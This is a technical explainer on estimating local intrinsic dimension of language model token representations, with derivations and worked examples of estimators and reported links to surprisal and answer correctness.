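# Local intrinsic dimension of token representations as a measure of surprise and truthfulness in language models

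## Hidden states, surprise and the dimension of a set of points

Local intrinsic dimension (LID) is the number of independent directions that data fill around a given point, estimated from the distances between that point and its nearest neighbours. Researchers have recently computed it on the vectors inside large language models. They want to know whether the geometry of those vectors can show that a text is surprising to a model, or that the model's answer is wrong, without anyone reading the output.

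Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024), in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, argue that uncertainty is hard to compute from output probabilities when a model answers in free text, because the number of possible answers is unlimited. Another approach is to train a classifier on the model's internal vectors to find a "truthful direction", but such directions often change with the task, the layer and the wording of the prompt. A dimension estimate doesn't require a trained classifier, though it does need other points for comparison.

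### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers that each update them. The vector for one token at one layer is that token's hidden state at that layer. In Llama-2-7B, one of the models Yin and colleagues studied, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so it is a point in a space with 4,096 axes.

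One text therefore gives a cloud of points at every layer. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) used four models with 32 layers each and cut every text to 1,024 tokens, so each model produces 32 clouds of 1,024 points per text.

Each layer computes the hidden state at a position from the previous layer's states at that position and all earlier ones, but not later ones. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) point out in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the hidden state at the final position therefore carries information about the entire input. Researchers usually use this state when they want a single point to represent a whole text.

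After the last layer, a linear map turns the hidden state into one score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives every token a probability of coming next. To write text, the model picks a token from this distribution, appends it and repeats the process.

### Surprisal, cross-entropy and contextual entropy

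The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) illustrates the idea with the opening "The capital of France is". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model allows only four continuations:

| Next token | Probability | Surprisal in bits | Probability × surprisal |
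|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| located | 1/4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| home | 1/8 | 3 | 0.375 |
| Tokyo | 1/8 | 3 | 0.375 |

If the text goes on with "Paris", the surprisal is 1 bit; if it goes on with "Tokyo", 3 bits. A token that the model was certain of has a surprisal of 0, and one with probability 0.001 has a surprisal of about 10 bits. (These figures use logarithms to base 2. Many papers use natural logarithms and count in nats, which multiplies everything by about 0.69.)

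The last column adds up to 1.75 bits. This is the contextual entropy, the surprisal that the model expects before the next token is known:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid \text{context}) \log p(v \mid \text{context})$$

Surprisal can be large at a position where contextual entropy is close to zero. This happens, for example, when a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.99 and the text then reads "Tokyo".

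Averaging the surprisal over all N tokens of a text gives the cross-entropy loss, the number that training pushes down:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Four tokens with surprisals of 1, 3, 0.5 and 1.5 bits have an average surprisal, or cross-entropy, of 1.5 bits per token. If the model's probabilities fit the text, this average should be close to the average contextual entropy over a long text. Viswanathan and colleagues found this to be roughly true for Llama 3 8B.

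For a language model, "surprise" is only a name for a low probability. The link with surprise in the ordinary sense comes from studies of reading. Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*, compared language models' surprisal with eye-tracking records. Surprisal improved predictions of reading time in all eleven languages, and contextual entropy improved them further in most.

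Surprise is also distinct from error. A model can give high probability to a false sentence it writes and low probability to a true sentence it reads. A geometric measure that tracks surprisal would not necessarily track truth, so each link needs separate evidence.

### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension (ID) of a set of points is the smallest number of coordinates that describes them without much loss of information. For example, each point on a sheet of paper rolled loosely into a scroll has three coordinates in the room, but two are enough to locate it on the sheet. The scroll therefore has an ID of 2 in a space of dimension 3.

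A surface like the scroll, which looks flat up close, is a manifold. The manifold hypothesis is that many kinds of data represented by long vectors, such as images and text, lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension. Some researchers think this partly explains the success of deep learning, since a network then has far fewer directions to learn about than the length of its input suggests.

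Principal component analysis, the most familiar way to count directions, counts only straight ones, so it would assign the curved scroll three dimensions. *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) compared this kind of count with intrinsic dimension in the image network VGG-16. At the last hidden layer, about 200 straight directions were needed to cover 90% of the variance, while an estimator based on nearest neighbours gave an intrinsic dimension of about 18.

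Strictly speaking, a finite set of points has no intrinsic dimension, because a sufficiently twisted curve, which has dimension 1, can pass through any such set (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*). The dimension belongs to the region from which the points are sampled. For hidden states, the estimated dimension therefore depends on which texts, and which tokens in them, supply the sample.

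The manifold hypothesis is an idealisation, and whether it holds for language models is disputed. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) calls it quite unlikely that all points in a data set lie exactly on a manifold, and warns that even slight noise can obscure the local structure. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) examines four language models and lists tokens in each whose surroundings fail a statistical test for a gently curved manifold. Those tests concern token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, so they do not show whether the hypothesis holds in later layers. Schulte and Rügamer deny that the usual estimators track the true dimension of a network's representations.

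### The dimension around one point

The scroll has the same dimension everywhere, but other data can be thread-like in one place and thick in another. A local estimate can detect the difference because volume grows faster with radius in higher dimensions. Doubling the radius around a point doubles the length inside it on a line, multiplies the area by four on a sheet, and multiplies the volume by eight in three-dimensional space. If points are spread evenly, the number of them within radius r therefore grows as r to the power d, where d is the dimension.

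Two counts are then enough for a rough estimate. With N₁ points inside radius r₁ and N₂ inside a larger radius r₂,

$$d \approx \frac{\log(N_2/N_1)}{\log(r_2/r_1)}$$

If 10 neighbours lie within distance 1 of a point and 40 lie within distance 2, the dimension d is log 4 / log 2 = 2. If there were 80 within distance 2, d would be 3. In ten dimensions, doubling the radius would take in 1,024 times as many points, which suggests how much data is needed to estimate high dimensions.

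The exact definition lets the radius shrink to nothing. Write μ(B(x, r)) for the probability that a random point from the distribution falls within distance r of the point x. The pointwise dimension at x is

$$d(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}$$

whenever this limit exists. To see that it gives the right answer, suppose the probability is c·r^d for some constant c. Its logarithm is log c + d·log r. Dividing by log r leaves d plus (log c)/(log r), and the second term vanishes as r approaches zero, because log r falls without bound. The constant c, which reflects how crowded the neighbourhood is, drops out.

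*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) defines the LID in an equivalent way. If F(r) is the share of other points within distance r, the LID is the limit of r·F′(r)/F(r) as r goes to zero. If the LID is d, increasing a small radius by 1% takes in about d% more points. The LID need not be a whole number, since real data seldom fill a manifold evenly.

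Ma and colleagues also use a drawn example to show why LID differs from density. An ordinary point and an adversarial one (an input altered slightly to mislead a network) each have 50 neighbours at an average distance of 0.19. Three measures of density do not distinguish them, but the estimated LID is about 1.5 for the ordinary point and 4.4 for the adversarial one.

The radius cannot shrink to zero in a real data set, so every practical estimate describes a neighbourhood of finite size. Most estimators fix the number of neighbours and compare their distances, instead of fixing two radii and counting the points within each.

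### From image networks to language models

Dimension estimates entered deep learning through image recognition. Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018), in *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, found dimensions of 16 and 19 for two networks that represent each image with 512 numbers. In the same year, Ma and colleagues used high LID to detect adversarial images. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, reported that the method failed on adversarial images crafted against a different network. This was an early sign that a difference in LID found in one set-up may not appear in another.

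Ansuini and colleagues then measured the dimension across the layers of 14 image networks. It typically rose in the early layers, peaking at 100 to 120 in two common families, and fell to between about 12 and 25 in the last hidden layer. Networks with a lower dimension in the last hidden layer made fewer errors on new images, with a correlation of 0.94 between dimension and error rate. Networks with random weights did not show the rise and fall.

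Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, applied the method to transformers, the architecture of today's language models. Their main results are for protein and image models, and their runs on text were only preliminary. Later work focused on language. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) estimates a dimension of about 5 to 38 for hidden states of 768 to 4,096 numbers, and *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) finds that the dimension peaks in the middle layers of every model it tests. *Less is More* (2025) estimates the dimension around individual token vectors and finds that it varies between regions of the space within a single model.

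### Three reported relations

The case for LID as a measure of surprise and truthfulness rests on these findings:

- Viswanathan and colleagues found that texts with a higher average surprisal have hidden states of higher intrinsic dimension.
- They also found that shuffling the tokens of a text raises the dimension of its hidden states.
- Yin and colleagues found that the hidden states of wrong answers have a higher LID than those of right answers.

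Yin and colleagues hypothesize that true answers have lower local intrinsic dimension than wrong ones because they resemble natural human language and have more structure. In their account, an invented answer mixes the human distribution of the prompt with the model's own, and the mixture takes up more directions. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a correct answer is also a model's continuation of a human prompt.

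Studies of correctness usually report an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose three wrong answers have LIDs of 16, 13 and 9, and three right ones have 12, 8 and 7. The wrong answer has the higher LID in eight of the nine possible pairs (all except 9 and 12), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because only the order of the scores matters, an estimator that makes every dimension 30% too low gives the same AUROC. A user who wants to flag a single answer still has to choose a cut-off, which the AUROC does not supply.

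Although LID can be estimated at a single token, most of the evidence on surprise compares whole texts. Viswanathan and colleagues computed one dimension per layer and one average surprisal for each of 2,244 texts, then correlated the two across texts. The texts came from a collection with 22 sources, so differences in genre could in principle raise both numbers together. The correlation does not show that the tokens with high surprisal within a text are the ones with high LID. The evidence on correctness compares whole answers. Yin and colleagues scored 2,000 answers per data set, each by its last token.

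## Computing the dimension at one token

Estimating the dimension around one token requires its hidden state x at some layer and a point cloud of other hidden states from the same layer. The Euclidean distance from x to each point in the cloud is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. Sorting these distances gives r₁ for the nearest neighbour, r₂ for the second nearest, and so on up to r_k, where k is the neighbourhood size. Most estimators use only these k distances from the vectors.

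In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* (2004), Levina and Bickel derived the maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE) on which most later estimators build. It returns the dimension that makes the observed distances most probable. Yin and colleagues chose it for scoring answers because it gives a value for an individual point, while many other estimators give only one value for a whole data set.

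### Neighbours as a Poisson process

Imagine a sphere around x that grows from radius zero, and count the neighbours as its surface reaches them. If the cloud has many points and each has only a small chance of lying inside the sphere, this count is close to a Poisson process, the usual model for events that happen independently of one another at some rate. Telephone calls arriving at an exchange are the textbook case. Here the radius takes the place of time, and each neighbour is an event. (Strictly, the count is binomial, because the cloud has a fixed number of points. The Poisson process is an approximation to it.)

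Two assumptions determine the rate. One is that the data near x fill a flat region of d dimensions. The other is that the density ρ, the expected number of points per unit of volume in that region, is constant near x. A ball of radius r in d dimensions has volume V_d·r^d, where V_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 (π for d = 2, and 4π/3 for d = 3). The expected number of neighbours within r is therefore ρ·V_d·r^d, and new neighbours appear at a rate equal to its derivative:

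$$\lambda(r) = \rho\, V_d\, d\, r^{d-1}$$

On a line, where d = 1, this rate is constant. On a sheet it grows in proportion to r, as the circumference of a circle does, and in three dimensions in proportion to r². In 20 dimensions it grows in proportion to r¹⁹, so nearly all the neighbours inside the sphere lie close to its surface. We can estimate d from how the distances bunch together.

Neither assumption holds exactly for hidden states. Viswanathan and colleagues found that the density around the tokens of their texts was roughly constant out to about the 20th neighbour in all layers. The hidden states of one text are not independent draws, because the model computes each one partly from earlier ones.

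### From the likelihood to the formula

Suppose the sphere has reached radius R and contains n neighbours, at distances r₁ to r_n. For a Poisson process, the log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the rate at each event, minus the rate integrated over the whole interval:

$$L(d,\rho) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log \lambda(r_j) - \int_0^R \lambda(r)\,dr = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log \lambda(r_j) - \rho\, V_d\, R^d$$

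The sum is large when the rate is high at the distances where neighbours lie. The second term, which is subtracted, is the expected number of neighbours. Without it, a very high rate everywhere would give the best fit.

There are two unknowns, d and ρ. The derivative of L with respect to ρ is n/ρ − V_d·R^d, which is zero when ρ·V_d·R^d = n. In other words, the best value for the density makes the expected number of neighbours equal to the number found. Replacing ρ·V_d by n/R^d removes both the density and the volume constant, and leaves

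$$L(d) = n \log d - d \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log\frac{R}{r_j} + \text{terms without } d$$

The derivative with respect to d is n/d minus the sum of the logarithms. It is zero when d equals n divided by that sum.

In practice it is easier to fix the number of neighbours than the radius, so R becomes r_k. The k-th neighbour then lies exactly on the surface and contributes log 1 = 0, so k − 1 terms remain. This gives the usual form of the MLE:

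$$\hat d = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{r_k}{r_j}\right]^{-1}$$

The formula also follows from how the neighbours are distributed in the ball of radius r_k around x. Under the two assumptions, the other k − 1 neighbours are a uniform sample from this ball, so a randomly chosen one lies within r of x with probability (r/r_k)^d. The logarithm of r_k/r_j therefore has an exponential distribution with mean 1/d. The average of the logarithms estimates 1/d, and the formula inverts it to estimate d.

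Inverting the average makes the estimate slightly too high. The average is right in expectation, but an average that is too low raises the inverse by more than an equally large error in the other direction lowers it. Levina and Bickel showed that the estimate is too high on average by a factor of (k − 1)/(k − 2), and that replacing k − 1 with k − 2 in the formula removes the excess. The variance of the corrected estimate is about d²/(k − 3).

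The MLE must use natural logarithms, because base-2 logarithms would multiply every estimated dimension by about 0.69. The base does not affect the two-count estimate, log(N₂/N₁)/log(r₂/r₁), because it cancels in the ratio.

### A worked example

Suppose a token's five nearest neighbours lie at distances 1.00, 1.05, 1.10, 1.16 and 1.22. With k = 5, the calculation compares each of the first four distances with the fifth.

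| Neighbour j | Distance r_j | r₅ / r_j | log(r₅ / r_j) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.220 | 0.199 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.162 | 0.150 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 1.109 | 0.104 |
| 4 | 1.16 | 1.052 | 0.050 |

The logarithms add up to about 0.503. Dividing 4 by this sum gives d̂ ≈ 7.95. The k − 2 correction changes the numerator to 3, which gives d̂ ≈ 5.97.

The two answers differ so much only because k is so small. The correction lowers the estimate by about 5% at k = 20 and by 0.2% at k = 500, the number of neighbours Yin and colleagues used. Five neighbours are also far too few for a reliable answer, because the variance formula gives a standard deviation of about 70% of the dimension itself.

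Doubling every distance, to 2.00, 2.10, 2.20, 2.32 and 2.44, leaves each ratio unchanged, so d̂ stays the same. If every vector at one layer were twice as long as at another but pointed the same way, the estimates for the two layers would agree. Stretching the cloud in only some directions changes the ratios and therefore the estimate.

Adding the same amount to each distance greatly increases the estimate. If the five distances were 2.00, 2.05, 2.10, 2.16 and 2.22, the gaps between them would be unchanged, but their ratios would be closer to one. The logarithms would add up to only 0.267, and the uncorrected d̂ would be about 15.

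Ratios near one indicate a high dimension because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is near its surface. Half of the points in a disc lie farther from the centre than 0.71 of the radius, compared with 0.92 in 8 dimensions and 0.97 in 20. A token whose neighbours are all at nearly the same distance therefore gets a high LID, whatever the reason. The formula does not cap the estimate at the number of vector components, and Binnie and colleagues point out that estimators of this kind can return a dimension higher than that of the space containing the points.

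### TwoNN, the smallest neighbourhood

The density is less likely to be constant, and the region flat, in a large neighbourhood. The TwoNN estimator, introduced by Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, therefore uses only each point's two nearest neighbours.

Let q be the ratio r₂/r₁ (most papers write μ). The ball out to the first neighbour has volume V_d·r₁^d, and the shell between the first and second neighbours has volume V_d·(r₂^d − r₁^d). In a Poisson process these two volumes are independent draws from the same exponential distribution, just as the waiting times between successive calls are. The shell's volume divided by the ball's is q^d − 1, and for two such draws this quotient exceeds any number t with probability 1/(1 + t). Setting t = q^d − 1 gives

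$$P\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > q\right) = q^{-d}$$

This is a Pareto distribution, and it does not depend on the density ρ. Half of the ratios should exceed 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.07 in ten.

Fitting the distribution takes one ratio from every point in the cloud. Write F(q) for the share of points whose ratio is at most q. Taking logarithms of the Pareto law gives

$$-\log(1 - F(q)) = d \log q$$

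so a plot of the left side against log q should be a straight line through the origin with slope d. Facco and colleagues sort the N ratios, set F equal to i/N for the i-th smallest, and fit such a line.

They leave out the largest 10% of the ratios because a few extreme values can change the slope of the fitted line. In one test, they drew 2,500 points from a 20-dimensional distribution that produces many points far from the center. The estimated dimension was 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 without the largest 10%. For a 14-dimensional cube, leaving them out only changed the estimate from 14.09 to 13.91.

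A line is not the only way to fit the law. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, give the maximum-likelihood version, which needs no plot:

$$\hat d = \frac{N-1}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log q_i}$$

The R package *intRinsic* (2021) offers both methods, and a Bayesian one that returns a probability distribution over d instead of a single value.

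TwoNN needs the whole cloud because one ratio contains very little information. Setting k = 2 in the MLE gives d̂ = 1/log(r₂/r₁) for a single token. In the worked example this is 1/log 1.05, or about 20.5, whereas using five neighbours gave 7.95. If the second neighbour had been at distance 1.02 instead of 1.05, the estimate would have been about 50.

If the true dimension is 10 and all the assumptions hold, an estimate from a single ratio r₂/r₁ would be below 4.3 for one token in ten and above 95 for another one in ten. The estimate has no finite average, since log(r₂/r₁) can be arbitrarily close to zero. The usual corrections do not help, because k − 2 is zero when k = 2 and N − 1 is zero when N = 1, so the corrected estimate is always zero. TwoNN can estimate the dimension around one token only if it is fitted to many ratios from points near that token.

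### GRIDE, a pair of farther neighbours

Noise also distorts the distances to the two nearest neighbours the most. Denti and colleagues placed 5,000 points on a spiral curve in three-dimensional space and added a little random noise to each coordinate. The curve has dimension 1, but TwoNN estimated it as 2.99. At the distance of the second neighbour, the noise was as large as the curve's structure and spread the points in all three directions.

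Facco and colleagues had dealt with this by discarding points at random, so that the second neighbour of each remaining point was farther away. If the estimate stayed level over a range of sample sizes, they took that level as the relevant dimension. Denti and colleagues kept all the points and used farther neighbours. Their estimator, GRIDE (Generalized Ratios Intrinsic Dimension Estimator), takes the ratio q of the distances to the n₂-th and n₁-th neighbours, where n₁ is the smaller rank. If the density is constant out to the farther one, this ratio has the probability density

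$$f(q) = \frac{d\,(q^d - 1)^{\,n_2-n_1-1}}{q^{\,(n_2-1)d+1}\;B(n_2-n_1,\,n_1)}, \qquad q > 1$$

B is the beta function. It depends only on the two ranks and makes the total probability equal to one. For the first and second neighbours, the formula reduces to d/q^(d+1), which is the Pareto density of TwoNN. For the second and fourth neighbours, B is 1/6 and the density is 6d(q^d − 1)/q^(3d+1).

The estimate is the d that makes all N ratios in the cloud jointly most probable, treating them as independent. With the second and fourth neighbours, this means maximising

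$$N\log d + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\log(q_i^{\,d}-1) - 3d\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log q_i$$

No closed formula gives the maximum, but a computer finds it quickly by a numerical search over the single unknown d.

By convention n₂ is twice n₁, so the estimator has one parameter to set. For a neighbourhood of size k, GRIDE compares the distances to the k-th and (k/2)-th nearest neighbours. Viswanathan and colleagues call n₂ the "range scaling". They tried values from 2 to 256 on one text of 1,024 tokens and settled on 4, so their estimate uses the ratio of the distance to the fourth neighbour to the distance to the second.

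*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) instead numbers the scales by the nearer neighbour, k, so its k = 2 is the same setting as a range scaling of 4. It uses a scale at which the estimate is stable. Schulte and Rügamer average the estimates at six scales, from the ratio of the distances to the second and first neighbours up to the ratio for the 64th and 32nd.

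At large k, GRIDE is close to the simple counting argument behind the idea of local dimension. The ball that reaches the 64th neighbour holds twice as many points as the ball that reaches the 32nd, so the ratio q of their radii should be near 2^(1/d), and d near log 2/log q. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) plots the likelihoods for dimensions 1, 2, 5 and 10. They overlap heavily at the smallest scale and less as k grows, so each ratio distinguishes the dimensions better.

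A larger k requires a stronger assumption about the density. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) proposes choosing k separately for each point, extending the neighbourhood only as far as the assumption holds there, but the method still gives a single dimension for the whole cloud of points.

### GeoMLE, a correction for curvature and uneven density

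Curvature and changes of density matter less in a smaller ball, but a smaller ball contains fewer neighbours. Gomtsyan, Mokrov and colleagues (2019), in *Geometry-Aware Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, try to avoid this trade-off with GeoMLE, a method that computes the MLE at several ball sizes and extrapolates to a radius of zero.

They begin by adding a correction to the rate of the Poisson process:

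$$\lambda(r) = V_d\, r^{d-1}\left(d\rho + r^2\,\delta(r)\right)$$

The unknown function δ(r) stands for everything that the flat, even model leaves out, and its effect disappears as r shrinks. Redoing the likelihood calculation with δ included suggests that the ordinary MLE differs from the true dimension by an amount that varies smoothly with the radius and is zero at radius zero. A polynomial in r_k, the distance to the k-th neighbour, can approximate this amount even though δ is unknown.

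For example, suppose the MLE around a token is 9 at a radius of 1.0, 7.75 at 1.5 and 6 at 2.0. The curve 10 − r² passes through all three values. Its value at r = 0 is 10, which is the corrected dimension.

Real estimates do not fall neatly on a curve, and some are noisier than others. Gomtsyan and colleagues therefore measure the noise by bootstrapping, which means drawing M new data sets from the original one at random. In each new data set they find the neighbours of x again and compute the MLE for each k from a lower limit k₁ to an upper limit k₂. For each k they record three numbers:

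- the average distance to the k-th neighbour, r̄_k
- the average of the M estimates, m̄_k
- the variance of those estimates, σ_k²

They then choose d and the two coefficients of a quadratic curve, η₁ and η₂, to minimise

$$\sum_{k=k_1}^{k_2}\frac{1}{\sigma_k^2}\left(\bar m_k - d - \eta_1 \bar r_k - \eta_2 \bar r_k^{\,2}\right)^2$$

Dividing by the variance gives lower-variance estimates more weight. The constant term d is the estimated dimension. The lower limit k₁ must be large enough for stable estimates, and the upper limit k₂ must be small enough for a quadratic to describe the error.

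Yin and colleagues used both this procedure and the plain MLE on language models. The procedure is less reliable in high dimensions, because the radii then cover a narrow range. In the worked example they run from 1.00 to 1.22, and the curve has to be extrapolated from there to a radius of zero. A small change in its slope over that range would change the result a lot.

### TLE and ESS, which use more than distances from the centre

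TLE (tight local intrinsic dimensionality estimator) gets more information from a small neighbourhood by also using the distances between pairs of neighbours. With 20 neighbours, this adds 190 distances to the 20 measured from the token.

Binnie and colleagues describe two problems with simply running the MLE at each neighbour too and averaging the results. A neighbour near the edge of the ball has neighbours of its own outside it. Including them makes the estimate less local, while leaving them out cuts off part of that neighbour's surroundings and biases the result. TLE leaves them out and adjusts the distances to compensate. It also repeats the calculation from the mirror image of each neighbour on the opposite side of the token, then takes the harmonic mean of all the estimates. The method assumes that the dimension changes little between a token and its neighbours.

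Expected simplex skewness (ESS) estimates dimension from angles. The documentation of scikit-dimension, a Python package, credits the method to Johnsson and colleagues (2015). ESS builds simplices, which generalise triangles and tetrahedra to any dimension, with one corner at the centre of the neighbourhood and the others at neighbours. It then divides the volume of each simplex by the volume it would have if the edges meeting at the centre were at right angles.

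With two neighbours, the simplex is a triangle, and this quotient is the sine of the angle at the centre. If the data lie on a line, the triangle is flat and the quotient is zero. For random directions in a plane, the average sine is 2/π (about 0.64), and in three dimensions it is π/4 (about 0.79). The average approaches 1 as the dimension grows, because random directions in high-dimensional spaces are nearly perpendicular. ESS returns the dimension whose expected quotient matches the measured one.

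Viswanathan and colleagues ran TLE and ESS on their texts with k = 10 and k = 20, and found the same qualitative pattern as with GRIDE. The agreement with ESS is more informative than the agreement with TLE, because ESS uses angles while GRIDE uses distance ratios, and these can fail in different ways.

### Averaging over tokens

Local estimates often have to be combined into one number, for example to compare the dimension of a text with its average surprisal. Levina and Bickel took the arithmetic mean of d̂ over all points in the cloud, then over every k from 10 to 20.

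In a comment on their paper, MacKay and Ghahramani (2005) argued for averaging the inverses instead. Suppose that every token has the same true dimension d, and treat the neighbourhoods of different tokens as independent. Write S_i for the sum of the logarithms of r_k/r_j at token i. The log-likelihood of the whole cloud is then the sum of the local ones:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[(k-1)\log d - d\,S_i\right]$$

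Its derivative is zero when d equals N(k − 1) divided by the sum of all the S_i. Each S_i is (k − 1)/d̂_i, so this is the same as

$$\hat d = \left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\hat d_i}\right]^{-1}$$

which is the harmonic mean of the local estimates.

For three tokens with estimates of 5, 10 and 30, the ordinary mean is 15. The inverses are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.033, which average 0.111, so the harmonic mean is 9. The token at 30 has much less influence on the harmonic mean. This is desirable if its estimate is high because k is small, since the average logarithm at each token is an unbiased estimate of 1/d, while d̂ tends to overestimate d.

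*Regularized Maximum Likelihood for Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (2012) describes using the harmonic mean as a remedy for bias at small k, and Binnie and colleagues report a significant improvement there. The harmonic mean is necessary at k = 2, because the ordinary mean of the local values does not converge as the number of tokens grows. It equals N divided by the sum of log(r₂/r₁), which is the same as the maximum-likelihood version of TwoNN except that TwoNN has N − 1 in place of N.

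Neighbourhoods overlap, so they are only approximately independent. The assumption of a common dimension is a more serious problem for language models, where the differences between tokens may be the object of study. If half the tokens of a text had a true dimension of 5 and the other half 20, the ordinary mean would be 12.5 and the harmonic mean 8. Neither would be wrong, but studies that used different means could not be compared directly. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* gives both formulas as options. According to Schulte and Rügamer, the harmonic mean is the usual choice.

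### The procedure

With the MLE, the whole calculation for one token takes seven steps:

1. Run the model on the text and save the token's hidden state x at the chosen layer.
2. Collect the hidden states that will serve as the point cloud, from the same layer. Leave out x itself and any exact copies of it, since a distance of zero makes a ratio infinite.
3. Compute the Euclidean distance from x to every point in the cloud.
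4. Sort the distances and keep the k smallest, r₁ to r_k.
5. Take the natural logarithm of r_k/r_j for each j from 1 to k − 1, and add them up.
6. Divide k − 1 by the sum, or k − 2 for the corrected estimate. The result is d̂ for this token.
7. If the aim is one number for a text, repeat steps 3 to 6 for each of its tokens, average the values of 1/d̂ and invert the average.

GeoMLE repeats steps 3 to 6 for a range of k on each bootstrapped cloud, then fits the curve. TLE and ESS replace steps 5 and 6 with their own calculations. GRIDE and TwoNN take one ratio from each point and fit a single d to all the ratios.

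| Estimator | What it uses | Gives a value for |
|---|---|---|
| MLE | Distances from the token to k neighbours | Each token |
| GeoMLE | The MLE at several neighbourhood sizes | Each token |
| TLE | All pairwise distances in the neighbourhood | Each token |
| ESS | Angles between directions to the neighbours | Each token |
| TwoNN | First and second distances at every point | The whole cloud |
| GRIDE | Two farther distances at every point | The whole cloud |

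The main results of Viswanathan and colleagues come from GRIDE, so they give no dimension for any single token.

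## Choosing the points to compare with

In the worked example, a token with neighbours at distances 1.00, 1.05, 1.10, 1.16 and 1.22 had an estimated dimension of 7.95. Suppose a researcher adds more text to the point cloud, and two of the new hidden states lie at distances 0.60 and 0.80 from the token. Its five nearest neighbours are now at 0.60, 0.80, 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10, and the same formula gives 3.75. The estimate changed even though the token's own vector didn't, because LID depends on both the vector and the cloud. Two LIDs are therefore comparable only if they were computed with comparable clouds.

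Researchers have used three main kinds of point cloud: all the tokens of one text, the last token of each of many texts, and a large sample of tokens from a corpus.

### The tokens of one text

A prompt-level estimate needs no data apart from the text. It measures how many independent ways the hidden states within that text differ from one another. Viswanathan and colleagues chose these points because a transformer works on them together, updating each token by combining it with other tokens of the same text. They estimate that the typical dimension is around 10.

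When all the points come from one text, its length limits how many neighbours a token can have. In a 30-token answer, each token has only 29 possible neighbours. The estimate also doesn't compare the text with others, so an unusual subject alone doesn't give a text a high dimension.

### The last tokens of many texts

In a dataset-level cloud, each point is the model's representation of one text at its final token. The estimate measures how many independent ways these representations differ. Schulte and Rügamer built such a cloud from 10,000 Wikipedia passages. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* uses the last token of each question because the model produces its answer from that position.

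This cloud suits short answers because each answer has to supply only one vector. An answer's neighbours come from other texts, so the estimated dimension depends as much on which texts are in the collection as on the answer itself. Some studies of correctness even take the reference answers from another data set.

Viswanathan and colleagues estimate that last-token clouds typically have a dimension of around 40, about four times their figure for the tokens within one prompt. They attribute the gap to weak links in meaning between the last tokens of unrelated texts. Shuffling the tokens raises the dimension within one text but lowers it across last tokens.

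### A sample of tokens from a corpus

*Less is More*, by Ruppik, von Rohrscheidt and colleagues, pools tokens from thousands of texts into a cloud of points. The cloud shows how a model arranges the tokens of a whole kind of text and how the local dimension varies from one region to another. The method suits comparisons made during training because the same tokens can be run through two versions of a model.

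They estimate dimension with a localised version of TwoNN. For most experiments, they take 7,000 texts, compute the hidden state of every token at the last layer, remove exact duplicates and draw 60,000 of the remaining vectors at random. For each sampled vector, they find the 128 nearest neighbours and run TwoNN on that neighbourhood alone, so each token's dimension is fitted to over a hundred distance ratios instead of one. They then average these dimensions over tokens.

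In one experiment, fine-tuning RoBERTa, a 2019 model, on 10,000 examples from a collection of dialogues lowered the local dimensions of held-out dialogues from the same collection by 1.19 standard deviations on average. (Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of data.) For Reddit comments and Wikipedia text, which were not part of the fine-tuning, the differences were only 0.08 and 0.10 standard deviations.

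Ruppik and colleagues also studied grokking, in which a model fits its training examples early but handles new ones only much later. They trained a two-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 197, this time sampling 3,000 tokens with neighbourhoods of 64. When the training set held only 10% or 15% of all possible sums, the model never learned to do the remaining sums, and the mean dimension rose and then stayed flat. In the runs that generalised, the dimension dropped at about the time accuracy on new sums began to rise. The paper calls this a prediction, but since the two changes coincide, it is closer to a way of detecting generalisation without a separate test set.

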